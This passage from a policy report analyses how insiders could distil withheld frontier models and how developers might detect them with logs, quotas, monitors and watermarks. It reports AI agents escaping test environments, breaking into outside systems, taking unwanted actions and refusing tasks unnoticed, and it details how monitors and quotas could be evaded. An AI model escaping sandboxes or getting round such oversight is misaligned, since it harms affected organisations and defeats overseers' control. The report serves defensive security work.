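Sokhansanj wants policymakers to focus on illegitimate access, such as false accounts, borrowed credentials and attempts to get around a ban. He suggests that developers and the government share information about offenders, with some protection from antitrust law, and prosecute them under the hacking statute where the facts allow. He also wants a government institute to study how much distillation contributes to dangerous abilities before Congress adopts stronger measures. He warns that if the law treated distillation itself as theft, large developers could sue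 legitimate competitors, even though those developers built their own models from other people's work.

By his account, the White House, Anthropic and the sponsors of a House bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act all treat distillation as a more serious threat, and people debating it in public often assume it is theft. An advantage of treating it as theft is that trade-secret law can apply to people who never logged in. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three affiliated firms. It accused MiraclePlus of giving Ding's company seed money, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). MiraclePlus denies that it invested, and China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions.

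The government acted under a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets. If a withheld model's answers count as trade secrets, the government could presumably use the same law against a foreign laboratory that knowingly trained on stolen answers. The hacking statute would be harder to use against a buyer who had only received a file.

Sokhansanj's approach suits the Mythos breach well but doesn't fully cover insiders, whose access is legitimate until they misuse what they get. Trade-secret law and employment contracts can cover much of what it misses without giving developers new rights over the answers they sell to the public. Google's contract, for example, allowed Ding to use confidential information only for Google's benefit. A developer could apply the same rule to its unreleased models' outputs.

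But proving the thief's intent could be difficult. Prosecutors must show that he meant to use the secret to benefit someone other than its owner and knew this would harm the owner. Ding's uploads to a personal account were good evidence of that, but a researcher's saved transcripts would look the same whether he planned to sell them from the start or only thought of it a year later.

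## Research agents at Anthropic and OpenAI: how many queries are made inside

An insider is harder to notice if his colleagues and their programs already produce far more text than he needs. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published figures showing that their own staff's use of AI models is very large and growing fast. The figures are self-reported, and neither company said how many tokens a withheld model generates per day, so that number has to be estimated.

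### Who queries the models

Many kinds of employees at OpenAI and Anthropic use AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the word "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. At Anthropic, lawyers, salespeople and accounts staff also use agents, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs*. These employees may not all have access to the strongest model.

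METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, provides better evidence that employees use withheld models. It spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR found Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double their estimate a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

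The estimates come from interviews and informal polls on the company's Slack, so they are a poor measure of productivity. But they show that staff used a model that wasn't available to the public and found it much more useful than the previous one.

The Mythos Preview breach suggests that contractors may have access too, and outside evaluators may as well. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, developers have given METR access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. However, Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models in its study of Anthropic.

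Anthropic plans to go further by having a separate group of evaluators work inside the company. Their access to processes, systems and data will be comparable to that of employees, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. This would help outsiders check the company's safety claims, but it would also give more people access they could misuse.

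Most of the queries probably come from programs. An employee starts an agent, the agent may start several subagents, and each of them sends a request at every step. Other programs query models to grade or monitor what the agents did.

### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

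Anthropic based the 26 percent on Slack messages and other work records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. The figure is a share of work, not queries, and a task that Claude leads might take ten requests or ten thousand. The number of agents is more useful for estimating traffic, but neither Raj nor Mint reports which models the agents ran. Many may have run cheaper models that were already public.

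A later study by Anthropic researchers, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August the agents that employees directed themselves worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. The study assumed a 40-hour week for employees. It calculated agent hours by adding up the running time of agents and subagents, excluding waits of more than 30 minutes, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*.

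Six agents running 40 hours a week add up to 240 agent-hours per employee, the equivalent of about 1.4 agents running day and night. At that rate, keeping 30,000 agents busy would take about 21,000 employees. Anthropic is probably much smaller than that, so most of the 30,000 were probably autonomous, unless the platform's count includes many idle agents. This matters for tracing a thief because an autonomous agent's queries may be logged under its own credential rather than a person's name.

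### OpenAI's spending per researcher

OpenAI published a figure closer to token use per employee. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of coding-agent inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. The research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, or about one agent running around the clock for each researcher.

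Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart of the median researcher's daily spending, which rose from near zero in February to about $150 in June, was no more than $165 in early July, and then jumped to roughly $600 by late August. His best guess is that spending jumped because staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. That would fit the timing, but OpenAI counts the spending at list prices, so a switch to a more expensive model would raise the figure even if the agents wrote no more text.

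OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

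### The reference corpus as a share of the traffic

Suppose that each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents writes 30 tokens a second, all day. Together they would write

30,000 × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 78 billion tokens a day

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The reference corpus of 5 billion tokens would be 6.4 percent of one day's output. Spread over 90 days, it would be only 0.07 percent of the traffic, or the output of about 21 agents.

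The assumed rate of 30 tokens a second is probably too high for an average. A model may write at that speed, but an agent spends much of its time waiting for a program to finish or a person to reply. The table repeats the calculation at 5 tokens a second, and then again for a fleet in which only a tenth of the agents run the withheld model.

| Agents running the model | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per day, all | Corpus as share of one day | Share over 90 days | Agents needed for 90 days |
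|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 30 | 78 billion | 6.4% | 0.07% | 21 |
| 30,000 | 5 | 13 billion | 39% | 0.43% | 129 |
| 3,000 | 5 | 1.3 billion | 386% | 4.3% | 129 |

Two published figures suggest that the lower speed is more realistic. Business Today reports that agents in Anthropic's interactive sessions spent around 80 percent of the time waiting for human input. An agent that wrote 30 tokens a second for the remaining 20 percent would average 6 tokens a second. Autonomous agents don't wait for human input, but they do wait for their tools.

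Anthropic also analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions from August. If they all came from the 30,000 agents, each agent made about 1,100 a day, or one every 80 seconds. That would be 2,400 tokens per decision at 30 tokens a second, or 400 at 5 tokens a second. A few hundred tokens would be plausible for a short explanation and a command, while 2,400 would mean that the agents usually reasoned at length before acting. This check is rough, because the billion may include other agents' decisions or leave some out.

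The last row of the table matters most for a withheld model. If few agents use the model, a thief's queries are a noticeable share of its traffic even when spread over three months. A developer that tracked only total traffic across all its models would miss them.

### The same corpus on one person's account

The share of total traffic also matters less if the developer looks at each identity separately, because the thief would then be very easy to see. Collecting the reference corpus in 90 days would take as much output as 21 to 129 agents produce, while OpenAI's researchers averaged about one agent each.

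A researcher collecting the corpus is harder to detect from spending. The corpus costs $200,000 at list price, or about $2,200 a day for 90 days. That is nearly four times what OpenAI's median researcher spends, but less than a third of what each researcher in the heaviest-spending tenth spends. Even if he discarded half the answers as wrong, he would spend about $4,400 a day. A researcher who was already a heavy user could replace some of his real work with collecting the corpus, and his spending would not rise.

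This comparison has two weaknesses. It uses Anthropic's list price, and OpenAI's internal models may have a different one. The heavy users' bills also include the text their agents read, which can be many times longer than what the agents write. Someone who sends short questions and collects long answers would have an unusually high ratio of output to input, so a developer that counted the two separately might notice even if that person's total spending looked normal.

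A smaller theft would barely stand out from normal use. A set of 1,000 samples, the size of s1's, would cost about $250, less than half of what the median researcher spends in a day.

Normal use is also hard to define when it changes this quickly. An alarm set in early July at three times the median OpenAI researcher's spending, about $480 a day, would have gone off for more than half of the company's researchers by mid-August. OpenAI could instead compare each researcher with colleagues in the same week, but this works only if the colleagues do similar jobs.

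### Ordinary work that looks like distillation

A developer that finds an unusual number of queries still has to decide whether they are suspicious. Developers distil their own models and use them to write training data and grade answers, so some employees have good reasons to send a model hundreds of thousands of queries and save all the responses.

In a documented OpenAI experiment on reasoning traces, staff had to save the teacher model's exact reasoning to train a student model on it. A thief's queries would look much the same in the logs unless the developer linked each batch to an approved project.

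Grading agents' sessions is also routine. To find out how often its coding agents succeed, OpenAI had another agent examine researchers' sessions and judge the outcomes, then sorted the tasks by how long they would take a person. Its chart leaves out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, so the grader must have examined sessions from many people. Whoever runs such a grader can presumably read the sessions too, which would give them the kind of internal archive a buyer of transcripts would want.

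Such an archive might be worth more than its value as training data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing it would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. The agents that do Anthropic's research must handle much of the same information. A rival that bought their transcripts could train a student on them and read them to learn how Anthropic builds its models.

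The content of the queries could still expose a careless thief. OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output by type of work, and code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. That category has grown since, as have technical help and the monitoring of training runs. Collecting the reference corpus in 90 days would take almost 9,000 samples a day. If an engineer who normally repairs infrastructure started sending that many competition mathematics problems, a program that compared his queries with his job could flag him. It would have much more trouble detecting a thief whose job is to make training data.

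People can't do much of this checking by hand. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their own agents write. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. A news item on the brokerage site Webull describes a case, disclosed by Anthropic, in which agents refused parts of a task and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later.

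At Anthropic, software checks every agent action before it happens, and a second system reviews activity afterwards. The second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people see about 50 of them. Anthropic designed this monitoring to catch immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. It may also catch some kinds of theft, such as an agent uploading files to an outside server. But the queries a distiller needs are reasonable questions with correct answers. These aren't dangerous in themselves, so a monitor that looks for harmful actions would be unlikely to flag them.

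### When OpenAI restricted its own staff

Internal use can also fall. In 2026 OpenAI had a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company allowed only limited, monitored use of the model, then temporarily paused employees' access after it took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed.

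OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs. It also built a monitor that checks whole sessions instead of one action at a time, and tested it by replaying a few of the sessions that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access several weeks before it published this account on 20 July. It did not say how many people had access before or after the pause.

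OpenAI was worried about the model's behavior rather than theft by employees. Still, a pause stops everyone from collecting new answers, and limited access leaves fewer people to trust and less traffic to hide in. The monitor probably helps less. When it detects a possible problem, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and may let the model continue. That makes sense when the model is misbehaving and the user is honest, but not when the user is the one stealing answers. Sending a copy of the alert to a security team would fix this, and OpenAI may already do so.

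OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. On 7 August, after early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it tightened its rules further by requiring staff to run the model in more secure research environments. In the following week, the processors allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by another 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop.

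So the restriction changed which models researchers worked on but hardly reduced their total use of computing power. This still helps against distillation, because a thief would prefer answers from the strongest model to answers from the ones his colleagues switched to. But these figures cover training experiments, not the coding agents that staff use every day, and spending on those agents rose steeply in the same weeks. If Willison is right that Astra caused the increase, employees were collecting more of its answers while OpenAI was restricting experiments on it.

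## Controls on internal use of GPT-6 Astra, and what logs and quotas can limit

OpenAI withheld GPT-6 Astra until it began releasing the model on 3 September 2026. In the month before, it published several accounts of how it was securing the model during development. The company was mainly worried that Astra would attack computer systems, either by itself or because someone misused it. The accounts don't discuss staff copying the model's answers, so we can only infer how well the measures would work against an insider who did this.

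### What OpenAI changed

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools to reach the internet, and cleared each type of work separately before letting it resume.

Astra wasn't involved in the break-in, but OpenAI soon restricted internal work on it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet new requirements, including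 isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, and stronger encryption of the weights.

Moving the work to the new environments took weeks. On 18 August many Astra jobs were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety research first. It was also cutting standing privileges, which are permissions that people and programs hold even when they don't need them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted a large paused training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that by the release the company had also encrypted Astra's checkpoints and set an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it.

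OpenAI also began monitoring everything Astra did with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it writes each token, and pass possible problems to automated investigators that look for unauthorised access, data theft and similar behaviour. The most serious alerts go to staff, who should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers.

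The monitoring system can respond quickly. In September a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured network service, and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But that model had crossed an obvious boundary, and a researcher who saves ordinary answers does not.

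He may not need tools either, since he could use a plain chat window to collect single answers like most of DeepSeek's. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says monitoring now covers most internal settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. It's unclear how much plain chat is monitored.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's Model 2 was a clearer example of a withheld model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the internal model in August, that it was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, and that the company had no plans to release it. Staff were using it heavily to write software and automate engineering, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

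Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in April and brought in about 150 product engineers. Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. By the end of August, it had extended after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of frontier agents. It was building further controls on internal queries, but these were meant to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weak safeguards.

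Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed a failure that is more relevant to distillation. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on some traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. The traffic came from platforms where about 50,000 contractors rated Claude's answers. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* adds that a setting for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging of their alerts.

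Anthropic still had the conversations, so it was able to use Claude Sonnet 5 to screen all 133 million exchanges afterwards. Claude flagged 1,197, and all but 62 of those came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly malicious use. They were looking for weapons research, though, so a search for distillation would need different questions.

The 133 million exchanges are 166 times the number of samples in the reference corpus. Many of the firms that recruited the contractors had weak vetting, and Anthropic thinks a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of them before April 2026. Any firm that kept copies of the conversations would also have a large archive worth stealing.

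Clubic also reports that in April some contractors at a data-labelling firm exploited a flaw to obtain a key that worked for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for two of those weeks. Anthropic fixed the flaw within 90 minutes of hearing about it from outside the company. This is probably the Mythos breach that Bloomberg reported, since the month, the contractors and the outside tip all match, but Clubic doesn't connect the two.

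### Guarding the weights and limiting the answers

Most of these measures protect the weights better than they protect the answers.

| Measure | Effect on stealing weights | Effect on copying from answers |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting checkpoints (OpenAI) | A thief can't use the file without the key | None, because approved tools still answer queries |
| Second employee approves access to weights (Anthropic) | One person can't act alone | None |
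| Restricting clusters' internet access (both) | Blocks or slows a large transfer | Blocks direct uploads, but not copying from a laptop |
| Fewer accounts with standing access (both) | Leaves fewer accounts to misuse | Small, unless the same people lose query access |
| Monitoring agents' actions (both) | May catch an agent copying weights | Probably misses ordinary questions |
| Pausing work on a model (OpenAI) | Small, because the file still exists | Stops new answers from the paused work |

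Neither company appears to have published a quota on how much an employee can query its unreleased models. Anthropic has published more about how it reviews logs. Its February risk report says an automated supervisor checked, for more than 90 percent of employees, at least a tenth of the edits and commands made by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The supervisor raised about 10,000 flags a week. Other models filtered and summarised these, and a researcher read about 20 full transcripts.

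Anthropic later reported about 100,000 flags and 50 transcripts read by people. If the two counts are comparable, the share of flagged transcripts that people read fell from one in 500 to one in 2,000. The supervisor also looks for misbehaving agents. A separate security team monitors servers and employees' computers for malicious insiders, but the February report doesn't specify whether the team looks at how much employees query the models.

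The same report's security standard isn't meant to stop "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. An employee who can only send queries doesn't fit that definition, but the standard concerns theft of weights, so it doesn't protect against him copying the model's answers either.

Saved logs can also go unread for a long time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models broke into three organisations' real systems during security tests. The earliest break-in was in April, but Anthropic only began reviewing the transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. An insider's queries would look far less alarming than the transcripts of these tests.

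### What a useful log records

The following invented log entry would help an investigator. An agent started by a named engineer sent 3,200 requests to a withheld model's 12 August checkpoint, for an approved coding benchmark. It received 19 million tokens, including full reasoning, and wrote them to the benchmark team's storage.

Each log entry should record the model version, the stated purpose, and separate counts of tokens read and written, because a thief could exploit the absence of any of these. The version lets the developer see when someone is collecting answers from an unfinished model that few people use. Separate token counts help distinguish long answers to short questions from ordinary agent work, and the stated purpose lets software compare the requests with the project. The entry should also show whether the tool returned reasoning or token probabilities, since both are useful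 for distillation.

The name of the responsible person is the easiest detail to lose. When an employee starts an agent and that agent starts ten more, each may have its own credential. If the log records only those credentials, one heavy user looks like 11 light ones. The developer can fix this by having each agent pass the employee's name to the agents it starts, then adding up all activity under that name. Agents that run for months also need a new owner when the responsible employee changes teams.

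Shared service accounts also make it hard to tell who sent a query. Suppose 20 people run a grading program that queries the model under one account. Any of them could add a few thousand questions of their own, and an investigator who noticed would have 20 suspects. Issuing a short-lived credential for each job, tied to whoever started it, would narrow the search to that person or someone using their login.

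The destination of an answer is the hardest detail to record. The server running the model can log which machine sent the request, but not what happened to the answer afterwards. To trace the answer, the developer has to connect the query log with records from storage systems and laptops. Even then, a thief can break the connection by pasting the text into another program, as Linwei Ding did at Google.

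A log that contains every prompt and answer is also a ready-made training set. Deleting the text quickly would leave less to steal, but Anthropic could check 11 months of contractor conversations only because it had kept them. A reasonable compromise is to let security staff search the names, counts and times freely but require a second person's approval to open the text.

### Outside signals that still work inside

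The table takes the signs that exposed outside distillers and applies them to a developer's own staff. Nobody appears to have published a test of these signs on staff, so the right-hand column is a judgement.

| Sign of an outside distiller | Value inside the company |
|---|---|
| Many accounts share payment details or infrastructure | None, because all staff share the company's systems |
| Traffic arrives through proxy services | Good against an intruder, none against an insider at his desk |
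| A new account reaches its limit at once | Some for a new employee, little for a new agent |
| Users switch quickly to a new model | None, because colleagues do the same |
| Prompts repeat and cover only a few skills | Weak for staff who test models or make training data, better for others |
| Prompts try to extract hidden reasoning | Strong if the person's tools hide reasoning, none if they display it |

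The best remaining way to detect an intruder is to check where requests come from. For its most sensitive systems, Anthropic already rejects requests from outside approved networks, even with valid credentials. The same rule for query keys would stop an outsider from using a stolen key on his own computer. He would then have to work through an employee's machine, where the employee or the security team might notice him.

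A developer also knows more about its employees than about its customers. It can compare an employee's queries with his job and check whether he has resigned, so a researcher who doubles his saved transcripts in his last month should stand out.

The developer could test such checks by asking a few trusted employees to collect 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples without warning the staff who monitor the logs, then recording which collections those staff notice and how long it takes. OpenAI already tests its sandboxes by having its own models attack them, so a drill like this would be a fairly small addition.

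### Working out a quota

Suppose each identity can collect at most Q output tokens a day. Someone who controls k identities for T days can then collect k × Q × T tokens. To keep that below the reference corpus, the quota must satisfy

Q < 5,000,000,000 / (k × T)

For three identities over 180 days, Q, the daily limit per identity, has to stay under about 9.3 million tokens. An agent writing continuously at 30 tokens a second produces about 2.6 million tokens a day, so each identity could run roughly 3.6 such agents. At 5 tokens a second, which is probably closer to a real agent's average, it could run about 21. The table gives Q for other cases.

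| Identities | 30 days | 180 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 million | 28 million | 14 million |
| 3 | 56 million | 9.3 million | 4.6 million |
| 10 | 17 million | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |

Most researchers could probably work within a limit of 9.3 million output tokens a day, which would cost about $370 at the list price of $40 per million. OpenAI's median researcher was using about $600 a day of agents' work, but this includes the text the agents read. If a quarter of the bill were for output at the same price, the median researcher's agents would write under 4 million tokens a day. A researcher at the 90th percentile, who used $7,000 a day, would need an exemption because their agents would write about 44 million. A thief would then try to recruit someone with an exemption or get one themselves.

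The formula assumes that the thief uses his whole quota for stealing and keeps every answer. If he used half of it for his job and threw away half of the stolen answers, a quota of 37 million would have the same effect. A developer could use this to justify a looser limit, but a thief with little real work to do could use more of the quota for stealing than the calculation assumes.

The number of identities one employee can use is a bigger weakness. If every agent's credential has its own quota of 9.3 million, an employee who can start 100 agents can collect the corpus in under six days. The quota therefore has to apply to the employee and be shared by all the agents he starts.

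How long a quota must hold depends on the developer's release plans. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* cites a report that both companies relied heavily on Astra's outputs for models released by mid-October, about six weeks after Astra. Once a model is public, a distiller can collect many of its answers from outside, so a quota that holds for a month or two before a planned release may be enough. For Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release, the quota would have to hold for as long as the model stayed more useful than public models.

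A quota on output tokens would also not stop a thief who used the teacher only to grade a student model's attempts. One-word grades for 800,000 attempts would take only a few million output tokens, within a single day's quota, but about 5 billion input tokens. The developer needs a separate limit on input tokens, which would have to be much higher than the output quota because agents normally read a great deal.

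### Why small sets get through

At the same average length, 1,000 samples total 6.25 million tokens. One person could collect them in a day under the 9.3-million-token quota and have a third of it left.

Preventing this for 180 days would require a quota below 35,000 tokens a day. An agent writing at 30 tokens a second would use that up in 20 minutes, so the developer would have to give up most of its agents' work. If a thief used three accounts, the quota would have to drop to about 12,000 tokens a day for each account.

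A set this small could improve a strong base model at one skill, as in the s1 experiment, but it would not produce a broad copy of a frontier model. A quota can therefore make a thief choose between a narrow copy and a long collection effort that is easier to notice. But it doesn't protect answers that colleagues have already saved.

### Alternatives to one quota for everyone

Quotas by project would fit the way laboratories work. A team making training data might get 100 billion tokens, and a team repairing infrastructure might get 1 billion. This would make theft harder for most employees, but the reference corpus would be only 5 percent of the training-data team's quota. Someone on that team could also copy its approved output without making any extra queries.

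A developer could also require approval for bulk jobs, as Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to weights. It would have to add up each person's jobs over several months, or a thief could split one large job into many small ones. The approvals would also have to be rare. If the heaviest tenth of users exceeded the threshold each day, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers would need about 100 approvals a day.

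Anthropic reported in February that employees' review of Claude's commands appears weak against simple deception, probably because the commands are almost always harmless. It later found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. These findings suggest that an approver who sees 100 reasonable requests a day would probably approve an unreasonable one too.

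Restricting access by role reduces the number of people who could betray the company. If the company can be 99.8 percent confident in each person, the invented figure used earlier, cutting access from 500 people to 100 lowers the chance of at least one leak from 63 to 18 percent. But this sacrifices a lot of productivity if the model makes its users much more productive, as Anthropic's staff believe. A less disruptive first step is to leave the model available but restrict full reasoning and token probabilities to the people who need them.

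Tighter limits could reasonably start with contractors. The 50,000 people on Anthropic's rating platforms averaged about 2,700 exchanges each over 11 months, or eight a day. Many probably worked for only part of that time and had more exchanges on the days they worked, but a cap of a few hundred a day might still not affect most of them.

Keeping answers on managed machines works much better against a large theft than a small one. If staff could read transcripts but not copy or upload them, a thief would have to photograph the screen. At 3,000 characters a page, the reference corpus would fill about 6.7 million pages, too many to photograph. The 1,000-sample set would fill about 8,300 pages. Photographing those over 180 days would mean about 46 pages a day, which would take less than eight minutes at ten seconds a page.

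Such machines would also slow down honest work, because researchers constantly move text between programs. The rule makes the most sense for bulk collections and full reasoning traces. Staff could still copy a single answer into an email, as long as the software counted the answers they copied.

### RAND's levels for protecting know-how

RAND extended its work on weight security to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal these insights and defines five levels of protection against increasingly capable attackers. RAND designed the levels for insights, so applying them to a model's answers is an extrapolation.

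The researchers mainly recommend compartmentalisation, which means dividing information, people and systems so that fewer machines hold an insight and fewer people know all of it. This gets stricter from the second level to the fifth. The first two levels are mostly good practice that many developers may already follow. The third adds formal data classification, programmes to detect insider threats, and divided networks. The researchers think a normal company could achieve this level.

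The fourth and fifth levels would change how a laboratory operates, with measures that include isolated facilities, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these might be impossible without a government's help. Experts who took part in the study rated human spying as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers, which supports spending on personnel measures as well as software.

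Like insights, a model's answers spread across laptops, shared folders and messages, and a small amount can be valuable. But unlike ideas in a researcher's head, the answers all come from servers the developer controls, so the developer can count and log them before they spread.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a company might reasonably protect its weights at level four and its insights at level two. If it also protected saved transcripts at level two, the weights would be strongly protected, but material that could train a near-copy would have only basic protection. Dedicated insider-threat programmes start at level three, so transcripts from a withheld model seem to need at least that level.

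Dividing an archive into compartments would limit how much one insider could take. If a developer split its transcripts evenly among ten projects, a person with access to one project could reach a tenth of them. That tenth might still contain far more than 1,000 samples, but it would cover fewer skills.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, including against insiders, and how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. It doesn't limit how many queries staff can make. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to such a limit. It asks signatories to control who and what can access unreleased weights, and mentions limiting output rates as one way to secure the interfaces to them.

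That suggestion is meant to prevent theft of the weights, so a limit that met it could be far too loose to stop distillation. If a developer slowed an interface so that transferring one terabyte out took a year, the 20-gigabyte reference corpus could still be transferred out in about a week.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets both sets of rules. It covers released models, and internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from getting around oversight. For unreleased weights, it lists encryption, approval by several people and detailed logging. Its definition of systemic risk includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Copying a model's answers wouldn't directly cause harm on that scale, though someone might later use the copy to cause it.

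The American government has also restricted queries directly. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models, and Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Two weeks later the government allowed some trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It is unclear from the article whether the order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. If a future order did, the company would have to know the nationality of the person behind every agent's queries, which it couldn't learn from a log that recorded only the agent's credential.

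## Watermarks and altered outputs: tracing a copy or making it worse

Quotas and logs can miss small thefts, so a developer could also change the model's answers. It could watermark them so that it can later recognise a student model trained on them, or it could make them less useful for training. Researchers designed and tested both methods with outside distillers in mind, so we can only infer how well they would work against staff.

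### How a watermark gets into a student

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In one common method, software combines the last few tokens with a secret key and uses the result to put a quarter of the vocabulary on a "green list". It then raises the probability of the green tokens before picking the next token. The list changes at every step, so a reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. In 100 unmarked tokens about 25 would be green, and the chance of 48 or more is less than one in a million.

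Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, tested the effect of training a model on watermarked text. They had a Llama-2 model write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, with and without a watermark. They then fine-tuned an older Llama model on mixtures containing 0 to 100 percent watermarked text. The fine-tuned models picked up a slight preference for green tokens, which the researchers call radioactivity, but their average test scores hardly changed.

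The ordinary watermark test mostly misses this preference, because a student learns it only for token sequences that appeared in its training data. Sander and colleagues therefore used prompts likely to reproduce those sequences, scored hundreds of thousands of tokens, and counted each sequence only once.

The table shows how much marked text was needed, depending on what the developer can examine. The p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the suspect model had never trained on marked text.

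| What the developer knows | Can only read the suspect's text | Has the suspect's weights |
|---|---|---|
| The answers the distiller took | 1% marked, p below 10⁻¹⁰ | 1% marked, p below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Only other marked answers by the same teacher | about 10% marked, p below 10⁻⁵ | 5% marked, p below 10⁻⁵ |

A developer rarely knows which answers an outside distiller took, but its logs may show exactly what an employee received. This would put an insider in the first row, where detection is much easier. The logs don't have to match the training set closely. With the suspect's weights and 5 percent marked text, the p-value was below 10⁻³⁰ when a tenth of the recorded answers had gone into training, and around 10⁻⁶ when only one in a thousand had.

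### Recognising a copy from its text

A thief's customer may not release the copy's weights, so the developer may only be able to query the suspect model. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger test for this case, which uses a small, unmarked "probe" model. For any piece of text, the tester can calculate which small change to the probe's weights would make that text more likely. The tester averages these changes over the suspect's answers, then does the same for the teacher's answers under the real key and under 999 decoy keys that the teacher never used with customers.

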